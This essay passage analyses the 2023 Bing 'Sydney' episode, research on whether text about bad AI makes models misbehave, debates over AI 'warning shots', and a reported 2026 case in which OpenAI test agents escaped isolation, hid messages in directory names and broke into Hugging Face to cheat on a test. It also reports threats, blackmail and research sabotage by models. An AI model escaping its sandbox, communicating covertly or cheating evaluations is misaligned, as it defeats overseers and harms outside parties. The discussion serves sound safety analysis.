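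The mention of orphanages is better evidence than the praise, because ChatGPT could hardly have found that detail anywhere else. Companies also do not normally retrain their models within days of someone editing a personal website, so the new text must have reached ChatGPT through search. The experiment therefore supports gwern's first route, but it does not show whether the original hostility came from search results or from training.

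Newer cases are mostly isolated conversations. gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* includes a 2025 post by nseavia71501, who showed Gemini what ChatGPT had said about Gemini's code and got back trash-talking, jealousy and "a full-on revenge plan". The user provoked Gemini without asking it to play Sydney, and the exchange resembles the one in which Deepa Gupta told Sydney that a rival AI was better. But jealous rivals are common in fiction and in life, so Gemini could have responded this way without imitating Sydney. The directory also lists a Gemini dialogue about the problems of ageing adults, with what gwern calls a "Sydney ending". A user would be unlikely to ask for Sydney in such a conversation, but the resemblance is gwern's judgement, and a hostile ending could have many other causes.

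### Does reading about bad AI make a model behave badly?

gwern's prediction is a special case of a broader worry. If a model learns from its training text how AI systems behave, then stories about treacherous AI, and even researchers' warnings about it, could help to produce the treachery. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, made this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

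A reader of Turner's post suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI to see whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to mix such text into the much larger dataset used in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI along with hostile fictional machines, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

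The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers used the remaining third to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

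| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose good behaviour more often, which supports Turner's argument. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result can't be attributed to stories about evil AI alone. Adding good examples made by far the largest difference. Adding more bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-back questions. Even the worst model chose to misbehave only 51% of the time, so it had no real preference for misbehaving.

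Most people don't use base models, and a commenter on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* argued that later training would outweigh whatever a model had learned from such text. Suppose, for illustration, that reading about bad AI raises the chance of a bad character from 1% to 10%, and that later training then cuts the odds a thousandfold in both cases. The chances fall to about 1 in 99,000 and 1 in 9,000. The commenter would be right that both are tiny, but the second model would still misbehave eleven times as often, which matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

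Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on preferences between replies. When the researchers used a system prompt to request helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The benefit of the good examples therefore survived later training. However, the model pretrained with extra bad examples ended up better behaved than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. When they instead added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

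The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance, and they did not vary text about Sydney in particular.

Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests something similar about a much more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They think the model defaulted to the behavior it associated with AI characters in general. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

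Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic's claim that internet text about evil AI was the "original source" of the blackmail. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the researchers added stories about good AI without removing the text about evil AI. The added stories could have reduced blackmail even if the text about evil AI hadn't caused it.

### What a second Sydney would tell us about the first

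The Llama case shows that a model can learn Sydney as a character from text. This fits the view that the original Sydney was also a character, but it is weaker support than it seems. If the original had really been pursuing goals, its transcripts would still have reached the web, and later models could have imitated them just as well.

Sydney's fame cannot explain its first appearance either, because Gupta complained before the press coverage. Older stories about rebellious machines may have contributed, and experiments by Tice and colleagues make that somewhat more plausible. But those stories don't explain why Bing became Sydney when ChatGPT, which had presumably been trained on many of them too, did not.

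gwern noted that the striking samples of Sydney came from Llama's base model, not from the version Meta had tuned to follow instructions, and he thought the tuning masked the character. If so, a model that can imitate Sydney very well can still be trained not to behave like it, as one would expect if Microsoft's model behaved as it did because it had too little training. To be confident of this, someone would have to try as hard to elicit Sydney from the tuned version as people had from the base model.

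## Was Sydney a warning shot, and did it make later warnings more credible?

In AI safety, a warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Several people saw Sydney as one in February 2023, but they disagreed about what the danger was.

### What was Sydney supposed to warn about?

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong post written soon after Microsoft limited the length of conversations, made the most alarming claim, which its author admitted was mostly speculation. Bing often sounded like an emotional child, and the author thought this character would make "an excellent front for a sophisticated manipulator" because people lower their guard with children. In the comments, the author suggested that the model was doing this on purpose, and pointed to an exchange in which a user asked Bing to translate a tweet into Ukrainian.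 The user had removed the part that showed the tweet was about Bing, but Bing looked the tweet up unprompted, identified itself as the subject, and refused to translate it on the grounds that it was offensive.

One commenter was unconvinced. Bing seemed to run a web search for much of what users typed, and a base version of GPT-3 had also refused a similar request. Users could still get Bing to play characters such as DAN, who made much less effort to be likeable. If the model really had chosen to manipulate people by acting like a sulky child, the commenter would have thought it less intelligent than before. That last objection is a good one, because a skilled manipulator would have kept people's trust, while Sydney's outbursts led Microsoft to limit its conversations to five turns within ten days of the launch.

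Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that systems like Sydney are "alien", and asked why anyone would expect a huge pile of mathematics trained on the internet to be normal. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* quoted him and argued that it was "irrelevant" whether Bing meant its threats, since the concern was that the system was powerful and nobody knew how to control it. This warning is more about unpredictability than hostility, so it does not depend on Sydney having had goals. But the article also claimed that power-seeking and deception tend to increase as models become more powerful, and the later evidence for that is mixed.

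Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who commented under Hubinger's post, was more worried about the companies. He wanted Microsoft and OpenAI to share much more about how they had trained and tested Bing Chat, and why they had thought it was ready for release. He thought the episode could be a warning shot about the internal practices that lead an organisation to misjudge the safety of its own AI. Karnofsky took a similar view. He did not think Bing Chat posed even a remote risk of global catastrophe, but he wrote that companies were racing to build ever larger systems with very little idea of what went on inside them. He feared they would one day rush far more powerful systems to customers in the same way.

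A commenter called lc replied to Pope that Bing Chat was obviously ready for release in the sense that most software products are, because people found it useful and it posed minimal risk of an accident for the time being, though lc found its agent-like behaviour "spooky". Pope agreed that Sydney was not an existential risk, but thought a wide release would be a mistake for Microsoft because the search engine fairly often lied to its users and insulted them. When Pope doubted that the companies had known about this, lc answered that a closed test exists to find such faults. This answer is less reassuring because a user had reported the same behaviour in November, during Microsoft's earlier test in India, and Microsoft had not acted on it.

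Of these warnings, only the one about a manipulator depends on Sydney having had goals. Pope's and Karnofsky's warnings rest only on the fact that two large companies had released something they did not understand, which is true whether Sydney was scheming, undertrained or playing a character. lc's claim doesn't depend on goals either, because a system with so few ways to act could do only limited damage whatever its goals. lc and Pope could both be right, since a company's carelessness can do little harm while its product is weak.

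### Does a warning shot have to hurt somebody?

Safety researchers had argued about what counts as a warning shot before Sydney. One participant wanted to reserve the term for incidents in which somebody died or lost millions of dollars, arguing that evidence of danger would be plentiful anyway. For example, an AI trained to play a boat-racing game had learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. That was already evidence that an AI can learn to pursue the wrong thing, but it had not alarmed most people. On this view, the purpose of a warning shot is to persuade people who have ignored the evidence, and serious harm is much more likely to do that.

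Another participant doubted that such incidents would happen at all, because there might be only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one capable enough to take over if it tried. Someone replied by asking whether this is true of humans, who can kill many people, or scare everyone who hears about them, without being able to take over a country. Sydney supports the reply, at least about fear, because it frightened people when it could do little more than write messages.

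Others set a lower standard for a warning shot, one that doesn't require anyone to die. One commenter wrote that people should be pretty worried if a model, once its RLHF was removed, suddenly started writing that its real goal was to hack into its developer's servers. If gwern was right about its training, Sydney came fairly close to this description. But anyone who accepts Wentworth's point about threats will think that a model's statements about its goals are weak evidence of what it will do, with or without RLHF, so people who agree on the lower standard could still disagree about whether Sydney met it.

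The disagreement is partly about what "warning shot" means. Some people use the term only for a catastrophe that raises concern about something worse, and call anything smaller a "warning sign". By that usage, Sydney was a warning sign at most. The more important distinction is between providing evidence and changing minds, because an incident can do one without the other.

### gwern's argument

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, gwern took the reaction to Sydney as proof that there will be no warning shots. He was answering people who say they will worry about deceptive AI once a model has tried to deceive someone and failed to do any real harm. He argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing bad happened, since otherwise people would call it a disaster. People therefore have to infer the danger, and a sceptic can always infer that it was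 a minor bug with an easy patch. Promising to worry when there is a warning shot is then nearly circular, because people will only call an event a warning shot if it worries them.

He also thought that early attempts at harm would look too incompetent to frighten anyone. A small child who coldly threatens to kill you is funny because you know that nearly all children grow up into decent adults, but nobody has that assurance about AI. gwern later quoted a post by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, as an example of this mistake. Ng's two young children had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek, whispering loudly and giggling. Ng took this as a reminder that most abilities develop slowly, and was sure that people would see AI deception coming well in advance.

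The last part of the argument concerns what safety engineers call the normalisation of deviance, in which staff get used to faults that have done no harm so far. Investigators of a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant usually find a string of such faults. gwern thought the same had happened with Sydney. Microsoft patched the behaviour, users set Sydney's words to music and shared memes about her, and by August 2024, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY", people treated each new appearance of the character as another joke.

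gwern is right that an incident does not come with its own interpretation, but the circle he describes can be broken. Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a set distance apart, so when two planes come closer than that, it counts as an incident whether or not anyone feels alarmed. Nobody had agreed on a comparable limit for chatbots before February 2023. One LessWrong commenter has suggested doing something similar with politicians and military leaders, by getting them to agree in advance that a particular demonstration or incident would mean that something had to be done.

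Such agreements can fail if they are vague. According to one campaigner for a pause in AI development, everyone in AI safety used to agree that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to shut everything down. When Anthropic observed something like this in an experiment, the experts argued over whether it was what they had meant. "Everyone" is surely an exaggeration, but "deception" does leave a lot of room for argument after the event, unlike the distance between two aircraft, which air traffic controllers can measure.

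Readers offered gwern other ways to rescue the idea. One wrote that a dangerous AI needs both a lack of alignment and the ability to do harm. The lack of alignment was already known, the reader argued, so the warning shot would come when a system also had the ability to do harm and only luck prevented deaths. This is a useful standard, but Sydney doesn't meet it because it had no means of carrying out its threats.

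gwern rejected another reader's historical examples, which included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought people had recognised these as turning points only in retrospect. Three Mile Island killed nobody and caused what he called a hysterical backlash, while at least eight more serious nuclear accidents had nothing like the same effect.

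*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, contains a similar pair of cases. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company suspended operations, panicked drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

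These cases support gwern's claim that an event's severity does not determine how people respond to it, but they count against his stronger claim that there will be no warning shots. If Three Mile Island could turn people against nuclear power without killing anyone, then an event with no deaths can persuade people of a danger, rightly or wrongly, though it is very hard to predict which event will.

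The 2026 essay lists what an event would need to lead to effective action. It would have to come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, be visibly the work of AI, and turn people against further AI development. Somebody would also need to have a policy ready. The essay does not apply the list to Sydney, but Sydney fairly clearly met the first four conditions. It did little to turn people against the technology, and one LessWrong reader joined the waiting list because the transcripts made Bing sound fun to talk to. The nearest thing to a ready policy was Microsoft's own limit on turns per conversation.

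### Did Sydney help or hurt later warnings?

Some people thought at the time that Sydney was making others more alarmed about AI. Mowshowitz wrote that week that "a bunch of people" who had not previously been alarmed now were. A self-described layman who commented on the fire-alarm post had once vaguely expected the big changes around 2050. ChatGPT convinced him that they would come within the decade, and Sydney shortened that to five years. He thought journalists had never properly tried ChatGPT, so Bing gave them the shock that ChatGPT had given him in November. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited the episode to the US Senate in July 2023.

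A LessWrong reviewer of Hubinger's post later called the episode a particularly vivid example of a major corporation releasing a misaligned AI despite presumably having tried to align it. Willison (2024) still described it as "our first encounter with manipulative AI" in *Notes from Bing Chat*.

This is stronger evidence that Sydney was memorable than that it persuaded anyone. Most of these people were already following AI closely. Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years, so his testimony shows that Sydney was a convenient example, but we can't tell from it whether any senator changed their mind.

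The opposite worry is that dramatic claims about a fault Microsoft could fix made later warnings easier to dismiss. The commenter who disputed the manipulation theory thought that sounding the alarm over Bing would not work, because nobody could yet explain clearly why it showed an existential risk "for the right reasons", and that people might fix the wrong thing. The commenter later softened this view, accepting that it was reasonable for people new to such models to become more worried.

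Some of the alarm now looks overstated. The fire-alarm post said that extrapolating even a year ahead seemed to put the world on the verge of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A year later, no such AI existed. Readers who had taken the forecast seriously had some reason to trust its author less, but not Pope or Karnofsky, who had made no such prediction.

Karnofsky worried that people would take too much comfort from a better-behaved Bing, and this seems to have happened to some extent. A reader of Mowshowitz's roundup later found it infuriating that Microsoft and OpenAI had still not explained what went wrong, and thought Bing Chat would make a great "model organism" of misalignment, meaning a faulty system that researchers keep in order to study the fault. The companies had in fact offered a partial explanation, but once the product behaved better, they had little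 commercial reason to investigate the old version.

The same event could change different listeners' views in different directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a listener thinks a person who warns about AI is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful person raises the alarm over 90% of real dangers and 10% of harmless events, while an alarmist raises it every time. The person then raises the alarm about Sydney.

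| What the listener thinks Sydney was | Chance that the person is careful, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A real sign of danger | 50% | 47% |
| A harmless bug | 50% | 9% |

A listener who thinks Sydney was a bug loses nearly all trust in the person who warned about it, and even a listener who agrees with the warning gains none, because an alarmist would have said the same thing. Under these assumptions, a person can earn trust only by staying calm about some events or by predicting something specific that an alarmist would not have predicted. Karnofsky came closest to this in 2023, when he asked whether Bing showed the first signs of the risks he had written about, answered "yes and no", and said which parts did not worry him.

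Nobody seems to have measured whether Sydney made later warnings more credible. A good test would be to show some people the Sydney transcripts and others an unrelated story, and ask both groups how seriously they took a later warning about AI. Changes in public opinion would be much weaker evidence, because Sydney's threats came eleven weeks after the release of ChatGPT and a month before that of GPT-4, and any of the three could have changed people's minds.

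The closest thing to a measurement is a forecasting study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25% after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

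Surprisingly, a test result without victims would worry these sceptics four times as much as 100,000 deaths. They may have assumed that so many deaths would provoke a strong response and so make a greater catastrophe less likely. The study asked people to predict their own reactions and did not observe them. Still, it gives little reason to think that a few rude and frightening conversations would have moved such people at all, and it casts doubt on the idea that sceptics are waiting to see harm before they worry.

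Little evidence has emerged that Sydney was a manipulator, and lc was right that it would cause no great accident. Of the three warnings of 2023, the one about careless companies has held up best, since Microsoft reportedly launched the chatbot despite OpenAI's warning. If Sydney made any later warning more credible, it should have been a warning about careless companies.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

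In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called this the first real-world case of the loss of control over AI that researchers had long feared, so they evidently did not count Sydney as one.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect what the models could really do. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with approved software, and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test and broke in to get it.

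OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported that METR, a nonprofit research group, had found that 1,206 of them had been communicating through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 agents took part in the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff wiped the board while dealing with another problem, without knowing that the board existed. By 8 July the agents had built a new one by hiding messages in directory names.

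Sydney's transcripts contain nothing like the Hugging Face break-in. The agents there tried to get the answers to a test, and when something blocked them they found another route. People discussing the incident rarely ask whether the model was "only playing a character", because the break-in is on record whatever the agents wrote about it.

People still disagreed about what the incident meant, in terms similar to Wentworth and Hubinger's. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it had not, because it did what it was asked to do and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own. Cris Thomas of the security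 company Semgrep told Muncaster that the AI did not design the experiment or lower the guardrails, and that "humans did that".

The companies' responses differed much more than the arguments did. The table compares the main responses. OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), Axios reported the August one, and the account of the European Commission comes from The Next Web and Reuters.

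| | Sydney, 2023 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | Insults and threats to users | Access to several of Hugging Face's credentials and some internal datasets |
| How it became public | Users posted screenshots | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible |
| Restrictions | Five turns a session, which Microsoft began to relax after four days | A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August, then a pause in training and testing the most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |
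| Explanation | Short blog posts and a manager's tweets | A technical report, with a separate analysis by METR |
| Regulators | No known inquiry into the threats | The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and by December was planning formal investigations |

The turn limit shortened conversations but didn't change the model. OpenAI's plan after the break-in is a far more serious response, although three of its four parts are still about containing the behaviour, by securing the company's systems, monitoring its agents and responding faster to incidents. The fourth is about changing how OpenAI trains and evaluates models so that they behave better.

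OpenAI's openness was also voluntary. Booth noted that new laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said an earlier version would have covered the break-in, but the final one lets companies hide such events. Legislators had in effect decided in advance what counts as a warning shot, which is one way out of gwern's circle, but they set the threshold too high to include the break-in.

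### Do the responses of 2026 refute gwern?

They count against his flat prediction that there will be no warning shots. OpenAI had an incentive to describe the break-in as a bug in a test environment, and it did point out in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the behaviour. But it also called the incident a warning shot to itself and to the world.

However, the break-in is an imperfect test of his argument, which was about events in which nothing bad happens. The break-in had a victim, which had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. By gwern's definition the break-in was a shot, and people find a crime much harder to dismiss than a threat.

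The earlier events fit his argument very well. Agents had been passing messages and reaching the internet since May, and the first response in July dealt with the immediate fault but missed the underlying cause. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked from outside like a big warning shot, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company. Models had broken out of their test environments before, and staff had tried to patch each hole. This is the normalisation of deviance that gwern described, and it continued until the agents reached somebody else's computers.

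The September pause is better evidence against gwern. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, which is much closer to a near miss than the attack on Hugging Face was. So a company can treat a near miss as a reason to stop, even when stopping sets it back considerably. But OpenAI did this two months after a real attack, with regulators and the press watching. There was no such pause in May, when agents had also got onto the internet. Perhaps companies take near misses seriously only after one has led to a real attack. If so, gwern was right that early warning shots, including Sydney, would be easy to ignore, but wrong that nobody would ever heed one.

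Safety researchers have not settled on a view. Hobbhahn told Booth that the break-in was "an important wake-up call", and Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, expected people to look back on it as an inflection point. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is much more pessimistic. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI. After examining AI-assisted pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, it concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so it urges people to act without waiting for one. By that standard, OpenAI's pauses would not be enough, because the company resumed training within weeks.

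On LessWrong, one commenter predicted so many warning shots that people would get tired of them. Another replied that an incident only counts if it is scary compared with the previous ones, which would mean that each incident makes it harder for the next to count. A third had barely reacted to the Hugging Face news because it seemed so predictable, and complained that the French press had paid more attention to a ban on social media for under-15s. This commenter feared that governments would respond by regulating cybersecurity without addressing the loss of control. The worry that people would draw the wrong lesson and fix the wrong problem had also come up over Bing in 2023.

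A commenter who claimed that the break-in was predictable was challenged to name anyone who had predicted it. The challenger knew of one person who had. The commenter admitted to having made no prediction, but pointed to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. About a month before the attack, METR had found that this model cheated on its tests at the highest rate METR had ever measured. This warning named a model and a behaviour and was based on a measurement, and nobody had been able to give one like it about Sydney. Within weeks, the model was involved in an attack whose purpose was to cheat on a test.
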